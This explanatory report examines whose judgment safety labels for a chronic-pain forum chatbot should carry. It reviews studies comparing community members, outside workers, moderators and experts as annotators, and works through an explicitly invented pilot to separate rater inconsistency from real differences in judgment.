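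Neither *ModelCitizens* nor the study by Goyal and colleagues reports how often two panels from the same group would disagree, but the published figures for *ModelCitizens* allow a rough estimate. About 40% of its posts are toxic, and alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, ranges from 0.30 to 0.47 across the eight target groups, with an average of 0.36. If that average describes yes-or-no labels, two raters from the same group would disagree on about 31% of posts. If the share of people who object also varies smoothly from post to post (a beta distribution), and each panel's label is its majority view, two panels of three from the same group would disagree on about 23% of posts. That estimate would be 18% with an alpha of 0.47 and 26% with an alpha of 0.30.

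On this estimate, most of the 27.5% would have appeared even if members and outsiders held identical views. The true baseline may be somewhat lower, because disagreement between members and outsiders may have lowered the alphas. Still, the figure does not mean that outsiders mislabel more than a quarter of posts.

The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real difference. If two panels differed only by chance, each would be the only one to call a post toxic about equally often, so chance cannot explain why outsiders found more harm than members in most groups. *ModelCitizens* found statistically significant differences between the two sets of ratings. But its test treated the ratings as independent, even though each person supplied an average of about 49, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. In Goyal's data, the large differences were about equally common in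 both directions, which is also what chance would produce. Telling a real difference from chance would require a baseline showing how much two panels from the same group disagree.

### Disagreement among members

For some texts, baseline disagreement within a group is high. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to label social media posts containing a slur that some of their group have reclaimed. Six to nine people labeled each set of 100 posts, with one set per slur. Average agreement (alpha) across the questions was between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur, and no question scored above 0.33. Raters had trouble telling what the writer meant, and several described in interviews how their personal histories shaped their reactions.

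The *ModelCitizens* paper recommends treating members' labels as the gold standard for toxicity. Chance and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, argue that membership alone does not make labels reliable enough to be a gold standard. They recruited a small sample from professional networks in AI and gave the raters no training. They also had no outside raters, so the study cannot show whether outsiders would have disagreed with members more than members disagreed with each other.

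For *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) wrote 30 posts about immigration, religion and gender that sounded like ordinary opinion but that someone with direct experience might read differently. Half of the 104 raters had relevant experience, such as being a migrant or belonging to a religious minority. Those raters felt that the posts touched their identity more, but their harm ratings did not differ detectably from the outsiders' (p = 0.61). With about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that a screening question about background may not be enough to produce different labels.

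Apparent differences between groups can also disappear when the groups are compared with random ones. Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the demographic profiles of the DICES-350 raters and compared agreement within each group to its agreement with other raters. Chance could explain the ratio for every age band and gender. Among the ethnic groups, only Latine raters had a ratio that chance could not explain, at 1.14. Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed with other raters more than with one another.

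### Classifiers trained on each group's labels

Differences between labels matter to a developer if they change the model. Goyal and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model, one on each pool's ratings, and tested them on three existing sets of texts. They measured how often each copy ranked a toxic text as more toxic than a harmless one, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
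|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

No pool's labels were best in every test. The tests did not use the specialized pools' ratings as the correct answers, so they cannot show which classifier came closest to the judgments of LGBTQ or African American people.

*ModelCitizens* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, on different sets of labels and measured its accuracy against members' labels on 669 posts kept out of training.

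| Labels used for training | Accuracy against member labels |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Members' and outsiders' combined by majority vote | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

Members' labels added 10.9 percentage points, while outsiders' labels alone added 8. Switching to members' labels corrected a net of about 19 of the 669 posts compared with outsiders' labels, and about two compared with the combined labels. In this test, a project that already had a mixed set of labels would therefore have gained almost nothing by discarding the outsiders' labels.

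The classifier trained on members' labels had an advantage because members also supplied the correct answers. The result shows that members' labels best predict other members' labels, not that members are better judges of toxicity in general. Members' labels are still the right test for a developer who wants to follow a community's norms. The accuracy figures also look better when compared with how often members agree with each other. If two panels of members disagree on about 23% of posts, a second panel would match the test labels about 77% of the time, barely more often than the best classifier.

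### Running the check on a project's own items

A project can measure the same-group baseline in its own pilot with as few as three members and three outsiders labeling each item. For the pain forum, each reply would give three pairs of members, three pairs of outsiders and nine mixed pairs. The project calculates how often each kind of pair disagrees about a reply, then averages over all replies. If membership makes no difference, the three rates should be about equal.

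Suppose two members disagree 30% of the time, two outsiders 34%, and a member and an outsider 36%. The baseline is the average of the two within-group rates, 32%. Mixed pairs disagree 4 percentage points more often than that.

For each reply, that excess is the square of the difference between *p*, the share of members who would call the reply a breach of the forum's rule, and *r*, the share of outsiders who would. Two members disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two outsiders with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), and a mixed pair with probability *p*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average within-group rate from the mixed rate leaves (*p* − *r*)². An average excess of 0.04 therefore corresponds to a typical gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of members and outsiders who see a breach.

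The groups' overall breach rates might still be only 5 points apart, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall rate but not when they are squared. For the same reason, the groups have to be compared reply by reply. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) shows that pooling ratings from different comments before comparing groups can hide a split between them if each group objects to a different comment.

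*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared emotion labels from three African American speakers of African American English (members) and nine people who did not speak the dialect (outsiders). They labeled tweets, some of which contained many features of the dialect. For anger, agreement (kappa) was 0.71 between members and 0.50 between outsiders. Across the emotions, agreement between a member and an outsider often fell between the two within-group figures. The same pattern would appear if outsiders shared the members' view but applied it less consistently. Outsiders also saw more disgust than members did in the tweets with many dialect features, which is evidence of a real difference between the groups, but three people are too few to represent a community.

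Inconsistency among outsiders can also distort the previous section's agreement ratio, in which members agreed with one another at 0.40 and with outsiders at 0.25. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) correct for inconsistency in both groups by dividing the agreement between groups by the square root of the product of the agreement within each group. Two groups with the same underlying views should score about 1, however noisy their labels. If outsiders agree with each other at only 0.16, the corrected score is 0.25 / √(0.40 × 0.16), or 0.99, and inconsistency explains nearly all of the gap. If they agree at 0.40, the score is 0.63, which suggests that the two groups read the replies differently. Clearer instructions or more raters per reply might fix inconsistency, but adding outsiders would not remove a difference in judgment.

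The project should then run the shuffling test described earlier and report clear and contentious replies separately. If nobody would object to 90% of the replies in the pilot, even a wide gap on the other 10% will nearly vanish in the average.

Finding which replies account for an overall gap takes more raters than detecting the gap. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that attributing a split on a comment to particular groups takes up to about 20 raters. The forum could start with a small panel for every reply, then add raters for the replies on which members and outsiders seem to disagree most. It should analyze the new ratings separately, because a reply that showed a large gap by chance in the first round will usually show a smaller one in the second.

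## Giving a community's written rules to outside workers

When outsiders label data differently from community members, a developer can try to reduce the difference with instructions. Detailed instructions make outsiders agree with one another far more often, but few studies have tested whether they also bring outsiders' labels closer to the community's judgment.

### What detailed guidelines achieve

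In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 60 raters labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers randomly assigned 20 raters to each of three sets of instructions. The first group gave their own views. The second group used a short definition to judge whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, and the third did the same with detailed guidelines.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
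|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters who had the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave personal opinions, and both groups disagreed among themselves about similar posts. People with only a definition therefore seem to fall back on their own views. The detailed guidelines cut disagreement from about one pair of labels in four to one in sixteen.

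The guidelines apparently changed which posts raters called hateful more than how many. The agreement figures and kappas together imply that the rarer of the two labels made up about 17% of labels with detailed guidelines and about 20% in the other groups. If the same label was rarer in every group, the guidelines mainly led raters to agree more on which posts were hateful.

Many community rules are closer in length to the short definition. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), a study of rules on Reddit between 2011 and 2023, found wording that ranged from "Do not post users' personal information" to "don't be a dick". The second rule gives a hired worker almost no instruction. Facebook's moderators, by contrast, had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021.

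The pain forum's ban on unsolicited medical advice fits in one sentence. Before outside workers could apply it consistently, someone would have to write a longer guideline that settles borderline cases such as the sleep diary, and that guideline would reflect the community's judgment only if community members had decided those cases.

### Consistent labels can still be wrong

A kappa of 0.78 shows that the raters interpreted the guidelines similarly, but the experiment didn't compare their labels with any community's, so it can't show whether they labeled as a community would. For example, workers told to mark every reply containing the word "doctor" as a breach would agree almost perfectly, even though they would wrongly mark harmless replies such as "I'm sorry your doctor didn't listen".

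Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared workers' labels with a reference in *BABELSAFE*. They extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources on AI and used language models to generate texts that broke or obeyed the rules in 13 language settings. Hired workers read each text in their first or primary language, along with the relevant rule, and marked whether the text broke it. In each setting, ten workers labeled each of 80 texts.

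Individual workers' labels matched the reference labels 81.6% of the time. The rate was 88.1% for simple requests and 72.6% for chatbot responses that the researchers had designed to be borderline under a rule. Five language models produced the reference labels, and the researchers discarded any text on which fewer than four models agreed. The figures therefore measure how often workers interpreted a rule the way language models did, on texts clear enough for the models to agree. Rates could well be lower on a community's own contentious cases.

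Taking the majority vote of ten workers did not remove the errors on difficult responses. If each worker had an independent 72.6% chance of matching the reference on every response, the majority would match it on about 89% of responses, but it matched on only 82.7%. The errors were therefore concentrated on particular responses, where many workers read the rule differently from the reference, and adding more workers would not correct them.

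Some misreadings come from missing knowledge rather than the rule's wording. For example, an outsider may mistake an ordinary expression in another dialect for an insult. In 2019, Sap and colleagues tested whether telling raters about a writer's dialect would help. According to Röttger and colleagues, these targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not reliably eliminate it. A forum could likewise explain its abbreviations and running jokes to outsiders, but a glossary probably won't teach them everything members learn from years of reading.

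### Asking about facts and asking about the rule

The wording of the question also matters. In the study of invented codes for dress, meals, pets and comments, Balagopalan and colleagues found that factual questions led raters to report more violations. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the study used 2,000 items in each setting and collected 20 labels per item for each kind of question. All the raters came from Amazon's crowdsourcing marketplace.

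Each code had three factual conditions. For raters who answered only factual questions, a single yes counted as a violation. Raters who judged violations directly also marked the conditions that justified their answer.

Counting a single yes as a violation raises the total. If a rater has an independent 20% chance of saying yes to each of three borderline conditions, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. But this cannot explain all of the difference, because raters who had read the code also marked 11 of the 12 individual conditions less often. The order of the questions made no significant difference.

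Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Wrongly finding a violation could force a dog's owner to leave their home, which is more serious than wrongly describing the dog as large. The researchers tested two other explanations. Telling the factual group what the judgment was for, such as finding dogs suited to small indoor spaces, did not remove the difference. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated the code, did not significantly change the answers. Their explanation remains a hypothesis because the study did not measure how raters weighed the two kinds of mistake.

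The effect was strongest on meals that the factual group had disagreed about. The two groups' labels differed significantly on 63% of those meals, compared with 38% of all meals. The effect was much smaller for comments, where only 3.5% of items differed significantly. Training classifiers on factual answers rather than direct judgments of violation reduced their accuracy at predicting those judgments as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels.

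Studies that seem to use the same method can also differ in this way. The prescriptive question in the earlier experiment was "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" Balagopalan and colleagues point out that this is a factual question in their sense, because it does not ask whether the post broke a policy.

A forum should ask raters directly whether a reply breaks the rule and tell them how to treat close calls. Moderators may leave a borderline post up because removing it would hurt the member who wrote it. Rejecting a chatbot's draft hurts no member, so the forum may prefer to hold the chatbot to a stricter standard than it holds its members.

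### Members' judgments and moderators' decisions

Even members who have the written rules in front of them may not make the same decisions as the moderators who enforce those rules. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues surveyed 798 members of the forum for *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (2023). They defined members as adults under 65 in the United States who had commented on the forum during the survey period. About one in ten of the people they contacted completed the survey.

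The members largely supported the forum's five rules, with average ratings from 3.5 to 4.5 on a five-point scale. For four of the rules, more than 70% of members chose 4 or 5. Members also judged specific comments, nearly all of which someone had reported for breaking a rule. Before seeing the rules, they said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the forum's moderators would do.

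Members' opinions correlated only weakly to moderately with the moderators' decisions, from about 0.14 to 0.45 depending on the rule (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match). Their predictions of those decisions did little better. Opinions and predictions correlated with each other at 0.89, which suggests that members had little information beyond their own views when they guessed what moderators would do.

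Members then saw the rules and chose which ones applied to the same comments. They found many more violations this time. One rule requires direct replies to a post to challenge some part of the poster's view. Before seeing the rules, members had predicted that moderators would remove 39% of the comments reported under it, but moderators had removed 80%. For most rules, the share of comments in which members found violations was now closer to the share moderators had removed.

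Yet the correlations rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. The written rules changed how many comments members objected to without clearly changing which ones. A developer would have missed this if they had checked only whether instructed raters found breaches at the right rate.

The study had no outside raters, but if people who know a forum and support its rules cannot reproduce the moderators' decisions from the written rules, outsiders given the same rules probably cannot either. The survey may overstate the problem because it used reported comments, which are more contentious than ordinary ones, and showed members only the short sidebar rules, not the moderators' detailed guide. The hate speech experiment suggests that the detailed guide could have made a large difference.

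### How often moderators disagree

The correlations would also be low if moderators were inconsistent, because decisions that vary with who is on duty can't be predicted reliably. Koshy and colleagues asked four of the forum's 19 moderators to review 134 past comments, with two moderators judging each. The two disagreed on about 14% of comments, though published figures for this audit range from 13% to 16%. In an earlier audit by Lucas and colleagues, which *Venire* summarizes, moderators of another large discussion forum disagreed on 23% of 222 comments, a kappa of 0.46.

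On the same small, deliberately varied sample of comments, r/ChangeMyView members disagreed with the original moderation decision 30% of the time, and other moderators disagreed with it 26% of the time. This suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between members and moderators is variation among the moderators themselves.

Moderation logs provide a much larger but less direct record. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied about 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 Reddit forums, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven of these actions was part of a dispute, in which two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions. In many disputes, a person restored a comment that a crude word filter had removed, but the paper's figures conflict on how many. It reports that a person overrode a bot in 87% of disputes, but also that 54%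 involved only human moderators.

Logs also miss disagreements that would surface only if moderators reviewed one another's decisions. *Venire* reports that an r/ChangeMyView moderator said moderators are very rarely aware of one another's decisions. To measure how consistently it enforces a rule, a forum therefore needs several moderators to judge the same items independently.

Some rules are more open to dispute than others. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases in the logs but only 5% of undisputed ones, while format violations were mostly undisputed. A moderator has to infer the writer's intent to recognize trolling, but can check a format rule by, for example, counting characters. The pain forum's rule requires both kinds of judgment. A reply that names a dose is easy to spot, but whether a gentle suggestion counts as advice depends on how it comes across.

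Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models a forum's description and rules and had them decide whether a comment should stay, which put the models in roughly the position of an instructed outsider. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 on cases that had divided human moderators, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The models did not see the surrounding conversation, and stronger models now exist. But a more capable labeler still cannot derive from a rule an answer that the moderators have not agreed on.

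### Whose judgment the labels should carry

A community's judgment can mean what its members think or what its moderators decide. One r/ChangeMyView rule forbids members to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith. It had the lowest support of the five rules, and a moderator told Koshy and colleagues that the team adopted it because so many members did not consider such accusations rude. A model trained on members' views might learn to permit the accusations the rule was meant to stop.

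In other cases, moderators defer to members. Members of r/ChangeMyView can award a point, called a delta, to someone who changes their mind, and a rule restricts how they use deltas. One moderator preferred to let members award them for any reason. The correlation between members' opinions and moderators' decisions was highest for this rule, at 0.45.

The pain forum may need both kinds of judgment. If its assistant posts publicly, its replies have to satisfy the rule as moderators enforce it, so the moderators' reading should determine the safety labels. But a reply can comply with every rule and still irritate members, and only they can report that. The developer should decide which judgment each set of labels is meant to capture before writing any instructions. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a disagreement between outsiders and members is an error.

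### The case for written rules

A community has good reasons to prefer its written rules to the reactions of a few recruited members. Everyone can read the rules, including the thousands of members who will never be asked to label anything. A member who thinks a rule is too strict can say so, and if the forum changes it, the developer can have the affected replies relabeled. Members cannot challenge a panel's reactions in the same way, because the raters' reasons are not written down.

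Rules also help a forum treat people alike. The r/ChangeMyView moderator quoted in *Venire* said that "everyone needs to know what the rules are and how they're applied", and that people of every political persuasion stop taking part if they feel unfairly treated. Someone judging by personal reaction can easily penalize a newcomer for being awkward or a member for holding an unpopular opinion. A rule that lists what is forbidden gives both some protection from the majority.

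The survey of r/ChangeMyView strengthens this case in one respect. Large majorities of members supported the rules, but two members judging the same comment disagreed about 30% of the time. The rules may therefore be the closest thing the forum has to a common position, and a verdict from five members depends partly on which five the developer recruits.

This argument has a weak point, because in the same survey support for a rule's text did not extend to how the rule was applied. If a worker decides that sleep diaries are medical, members cannot see or dispute that decision, even if the rule is public. The forum gets the full benefit of a written rule only if it also publishes the longer guideline and examples that workers use. Moderators may hesitate to publish these, since some worry that greater transparency encourages bad behavior.

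### Testing the rule in a pilot

A forum can run a pilot to find out how well its own rule works. It first writes a question for the workers, such as "Does the assistant's reply break the rule against unsolicited medical advice?", and a guideline for answering it. The guideline should tell workers to judge only the reply and not the member's post, define the rule's main terms, and explain how to handle close cases.

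The forum then adds examples of past decisions with reasons, including some borderline cases. The training materials for *Venire*, for example, included three practice comments. Two were insults, one blunt and one indirect. In the third, a commenter called another person's statements misogynistic, which the moderators had allowed because it criticized the arguments and not the person. Workers who answered incorrectly saw an explanation and had to select the moderators' answer before continuing.

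Workers trained this way still disagree about some comments. *Venire* does not report how often the workers matched the moderators, but its accuracy figures for predicting disagreement imply that about 39% of the 200 test comments split a group of six workers four to two or three to three. These were reported comments judged under a rule against rudeness, so many were probably close calls.

Past decisions may help more if they determine the label. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities and 60 from two demographic groups. Some judged a new case with the written guidelines beside it. Others saw similar past cases with their outcomes and marked which ones were true precedents. When the chosen precedents determined the decision, accuracy in four of the five groups was 16 to 23 percentage points higher than with guidelines. When people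 read the precedents but decided freely, no group improved significantly.

All the participants belonged to the groups whose decisions they were trying to match, so the experiment does not show that outsiders would gain as much. The forum could still test the method cheaply. Workers would compare each new reply with a few that members or moderators had already labeled, and the matches they picked would determine the label.

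After a practice round with feedback, the forum tests the workers on replies that were not in the guideline or the training. Suppose five members, five uninstructed outsiders and five instructed outsiders each label the same 200 replies. The members and uninstructed outsiders give their own views, while the instructed outsiders apply the guideline. The results in the table are invented.

| Pair of raters | Agreement |
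|---|---|
| Two members | 82% |
| Member and uninstructed outsider | 68% |
| Member and instructed outsider | 77% |
| Two uninstructed outsiders | 72% |
| Two instructed outsiders | 86% |

Without instructions, outsiders agree with community members 14 points less than two members agree with each other. Giving outsiders the community's written rules recovers 9 of those points. This gain is useful, but it could come from outsiders judging more like members or simply from outsiders becoming more consistent.

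The calculation from the previous section separates the effect of greater consistency from that of a closer match in judgment. Uninstructed outsiders disagree with members 32% of the time, 9 points more than the 23% average of the two within-group rates (18% and 28%). That excess corresponds to a typical gap of 30 percentage points between the shares of members and outsiders who see a breach. With instructions, outsiders disagree with members 23% of the time and the within-group average is 16%, so the excess is 7 points and the typical gap is still 26 points. Greater consistency therefore accounts for 7 points of the 9-point drop in disagreement, and a closer match in judgment for only 2.

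If the instructed outsiders fully shared the members' judgment and stayed as consistent as they are, they would agree with members 84% of the time, so the 82% is also not an upper limit.

A pilot of this size gives only a rough estimate. If the improvement varies from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin of error on the 9-point improvement is about 5 points either way, not counting uncertainty from the choice of raters. The forum should report that range and not treat "nine-fourteenths" as a property of its rule.

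A fourth panel, of members who apply the written guideline, would help explain the remaining gap. If those members label like the instructed outsiders, the guideline differs from what members want. If they label like the members who gave their own views, they are using knowledge that outsiders lack, and more examples might give outsiders that knowledge.

### Telling a gap in the rule from a careless rater

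The forum can learn more by sorting the replies into types and counting how often each instructed outsider's label differs from the members' majority. The figures below are also invented and roughly fit the pilot above.

| Type of reply | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Rater E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy or personal experience (120 replies) | 3% | 4% | 3% | 15% | 3% |
| Names a treatment or dose (40 replies) | 5% | 5% | 3% | 15% | 5% |
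| Mentions a habit that helps many people (40 replies) | 90% | 93% | 88% | 85% | 90% |

Rater D differs from members fairly often on every type of reply, including easy ones, which suggests carelessness or a misunderstanding of the whole task. The forum can check by showing Rater D some of the same replies again. Rater D is probably not paying attention if the new labels contradict the earlier ones, but may be applying a different standard if they match. Retraining or replacing this one rater could solve the problem.

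The bottom row shows a gap in the rule. All five raters, including the four careful ones, mark replies about helpful habits as breaches, but most members accept these replies. The outsiders have probably read "advice" literally. If 30% of members and 89% of outsiders mark these replies as breaches, the squared difference is about 0.35. Since the replies make up a fifth of the pilot, they add 0.07 to the average, which is the entire remaining excess. Replacing the raters would not fix this, but adding a sentence and an example to the guideline might.

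The outsiders agree with one another about these replies, so only the comparison with members exposes the gap.

Before changing the guideline, the forum should ask its moderators about the same 40 replies. If the moderators agree with the members, the guideline is misleading and needs correcting. If they agree with the outside workers, the workers have read the rule as the moderators do, and the forum's members disagree with its moderators. Where members are almost evenly divided, no wording will make outsiders match them, so the forum has to choose a position or leave those replies out of the safety labels. The forum should test any revised guideline on new replies with new workers, since the first group has already learned from the old version.

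## Choosing which community members label

The pilot in the previous section compared outside workers with five forum members. A different five might have produced a different result, so the forum has to decide which members to ask. It could choose people who live with chronic pain (shared identity), people who post on the forum (active participation), its moderators (a recognized role), or pain nurses and pharmacists (specialist knowledge).

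| Ground for selection | What it contributes | How a project can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | Experience of being the person a text is about | The rater's own statement, or a platform's screening questions | People with the same condition disagree, many have never seen the forum, and some may claim the condition to get paid work |
| Active participation | Familiarity with the forum's customs, abbreviations and old arguments | Account age and posting history | It misses people who only read, and people who left because they disliked the customs |
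| Recognized role | Knowledge of how moderators apply the rules, and authority to settle doubtful cases | The forum's list of moderators | There are few of them, and their decisions can differ from members' views |
| Specialist knowledge | Facts that most members don't know, such as which drugs interact | A license, a degree or a test | A credential is no guide to whether a reply suits the forum |

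One person can qualify on several grounds at once, so a project should write down which one it used, but many do not. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 papers on machine learning systems that refer to experts or expertise. The papers often left the term undefined, and researchers rarely sought knowledge outside formal education and professional certification. By that standard, a nurse would be an expert on pain, but someone who has answered questions on the forum for ten years would not.

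### Local knowledge in Chicago

Some of the most detailed evidence that local knowledge changes labels comes from a Columbia University project on Twitter posts by young people in Chicago with gang ties. The researchers wanted a classifier to help outreach workers find posts that might lead to violence. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes hiring formerly gang-involved young people to put such posts in context. In *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) ruled out ordinary crowdwork for 1,851 posts with images because interpreting the posts required local context and the posts raised serious privacy concerns.

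Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared how two local experts and two social work students labeled those posts. A violence prevention organization chose the experts, a community member and an outreach worker, because they understood local language and gang activity and used Twitter. The researchers deliberately did not define the three labels (aggression, loss and substance use) for the experts. The students received an overview of the area that drew on local experts' insights and a step-by-step method for interpreting posts. They also spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users and received feedback on 100 practice posts.

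This study is closer to the developer's choice than most, because members gave their own views and outsiders followed instructions. But the instructions were the researchers' method, not rules the community had written. The table shows how strongly the raters' labels correlated. The last column combines each pair's labels, counting a label if either person gave it.

| Label | The two students | The two local experts | Students and experts |
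|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Loss | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Substance use | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

For loss and substance use, the students agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The groups differed over aggression, which one student saw in 2.9% of posts and the other in 4.8%, while the experts saw it in 13.4% and 20.3%. In about 18% of posts, at least one expert saw aggression and neither student did, and the reverse happened in about 1%.

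The published rates also allow a rough comparison of disagreement within and between the two groups. The students disagreed about aggression on 5.7% of posts and the experts on 13.4%, an average of about 10%. One student and one expert would have disagreed on between 14% and 18%. That excess corresponds to a typical gap of 20 to 30 percentage points between the shares of students and experts who see aggression in a post, by the calculation used earlier for members and outsiders. Each group had only two raters, so the estimate may not hold for Chicago more broadly.

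Blandfort and colleagues reviewed about a tenth of the disputed posts with the experts to find out why their labels differed from the students'. Most often, the experts recognized someone in the picture and knew the person's reputation or gang, or whether the person had been imprisoned or killed. Less often, they recognized a place or an object, such as a house where people sold drugs. They also read hand signs more precisely than the students, which could make a post seem more or less aggressive. They rated a post as more aggressive if it showed a sign made to insult a particular gang, but they considered a raised middle finger neutral, while the students took it as disrespect.

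Hand gestures appeared in 572 of the images. The two groups disagreed about aggression on 42% of those posts, compared with 19% of all posts. But gestures did not noticeably increase disagreement between the students, or make either student more likely to see aggression. A project with only the students' labels would have had no sign that gestures mattered, and hiring more students would probably not have helped.

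*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites the Chicago work in arguing that relevant experience does not always match demographics. The figures support this. Both experts and one of the students were African American, but each student saw aggression in fewer than 5% of posts.

Local knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have marked more posts to protect their community, since overlooking a threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have marked fewer for fear of reinforcing a stereotype. Both experts also had ties to an organization that works to prevent violence, so their role could have affected their labels as much as their knowledge did. The experts also admitted to some plain mistakes, perhaps because they worked fast. The explanations came from the experts themselves, in interviews about posts the researchers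 had chosen because the labels differed.

A related project used local people as advisers. For *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), social work researchers labeled the posts, and young people from the area explained slang and helped settle disagreements. On posts that two raters had reviewed, kappa for aggression was 0.94 before disagreements were settled. But raters also agree when they miss the same things, and a system that sends only disputed posts to local advisers will not catch those errors. Such a system would not have shown the local experts in the study by Patton and colleagues the 18% of posts where they found aggression and both students found none.

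### When expertise and membership point different ways

People who know more about a subject do not always find more violations. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) compared feminist and antiracist activists with amateur raters. The amateurs labeled more text as hate speech even though, as Chance and colleagues note, both groups received training. The activists may have been better at recognizing harmless uses of offensive words, or may have reserved the term "hate speech" for worse cases. Waseem selected them for their knowledge of racism and sexism, so the result concerns expertise, not membership of a targeted group.

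Community members can also lack the knowledge a task requires. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studied whether language models present ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's southwestern border as belonging to a single country. It covered nine such communities. One rater for each community scored 16 answers using a reference sheet about the community's history, names and customs.

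At first, a rater could qualify by belonging to the community or by having training in ethnology. Sun and colleagues then found that membership alone did not reliably predict whether someone knew the relevant facts. A person can know their own village's customs without knowing its historical or linguistic ties to people across the border. Before the final round, the researchers began requiring both qualifications. They give no figures for how members without the training performed, so the size of the problem is unclear.

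The difficulty is greatest when an answer leaves something out. A rater who has never heard of a cross-border tie cannot notice that an answer omits it, and will score the answer too generously. The reference sheet reduces this risk, but it also makes the labels depend on the paper's lead author, who compiled it. Requiring academic training also narrows the pool, perhaps to people who see their community partly as scholars do. The study had only one rater per community, so it could not test whether other members would have agreed.

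Similarly, members of the pain forum can tell when a reply sounds like the lectures people with chronic pain get from relatives, but few could tell that it fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction. The forum would find few pharmacists who have chronic pain and post regularly, so it would do better to ask members whether a reply is acceptable, ask a pharmacist whether it is dangerous, and store the answers as separate labels.

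### Recruiting through vendors and volunteers

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) recruited local raters in Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. They had to be bilingual adults who had lived there and had done relevant work before. The dataset tests how models respond to a short text combined with an image. In one example, a user asks "Should I gift this?" beside a picture of a clock, which is a taboo gift in Chinese culture because the phrase for giving one sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Three raters judged each response in a sample for safety and, separately, for cultural appropriateness.

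Commercial vendors supplied the raters in India and Singapore, and volunteers labeled the data from Bangladesh, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea, a vendor supplied raters for the English prompts, and nine of the paper's coauthors, eight of them graduate students, rated the responses to the Korean prompts.

Each route skewed the pool of raters. All eight raters in the Hindi and Tamil groups in India were Hindu. Singapore's 15 raters worked in Malay and Tamil groups, and Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that this left out Chinese Singaporeans, the country's largest ethnic group. The pools were also hard to describe, since the demographic details for Singapore and the vendor's Korean pool came from a voluntary survey that only 34 of 107 contributors answered.

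High agreement does not make up for a missing group. In Singapore, agreement (alpha) was above 0.9, but agreement among Malay and Tamil raters does not show what Chinese raters would have said. In South Korea, alpha was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. The Korean versions may have raised subtler questions, or the coauthors may have differed from the vendor's raters. These explanations cannot be separated because the language and the rater pool changed together.

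*Pluralis* had no outside raters for comparison, and its raters consulted written standards in borderline cases. It is therefore a useful example of recruitment, but it does not measure how much local raters add.

### Getting access to a forum

Vendors can find people who live in a country, but an online forum's moderators decide who may address its members. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to answer like members of eight Reddit forums on politics and diet. The researchers posted survey questions in the forums to check the results, but moderators removed the posts immediately and some forums banned the researchers' accounts.

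The researchers used seven substitutes for forum members, four who followed political news closely and three who knew a lot about diets. The substitutes searched each forum's posts and tried to answer as its members would. Their answers matched those of the language model GPT-4o on 50% to 75% of the four-option questions, depending on the forum. The match was lowest, at 5 of 10 questions, for r/EDAnonymous, a support forum for people with eating disorders and the one most like the pain forum. Ten questions are too few to show that support forums are harder to interpret. Without answers from actual forum members, a mismatch could be due to errors by the substitutes, the model or both.

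A developer should approach a forum's moderators before its members. This gives the moderators some power over the resulting labels, since they may suggest people who share their outlook. An open invitation that the moderators pin to the top of the forum is safer than a list of names from them.

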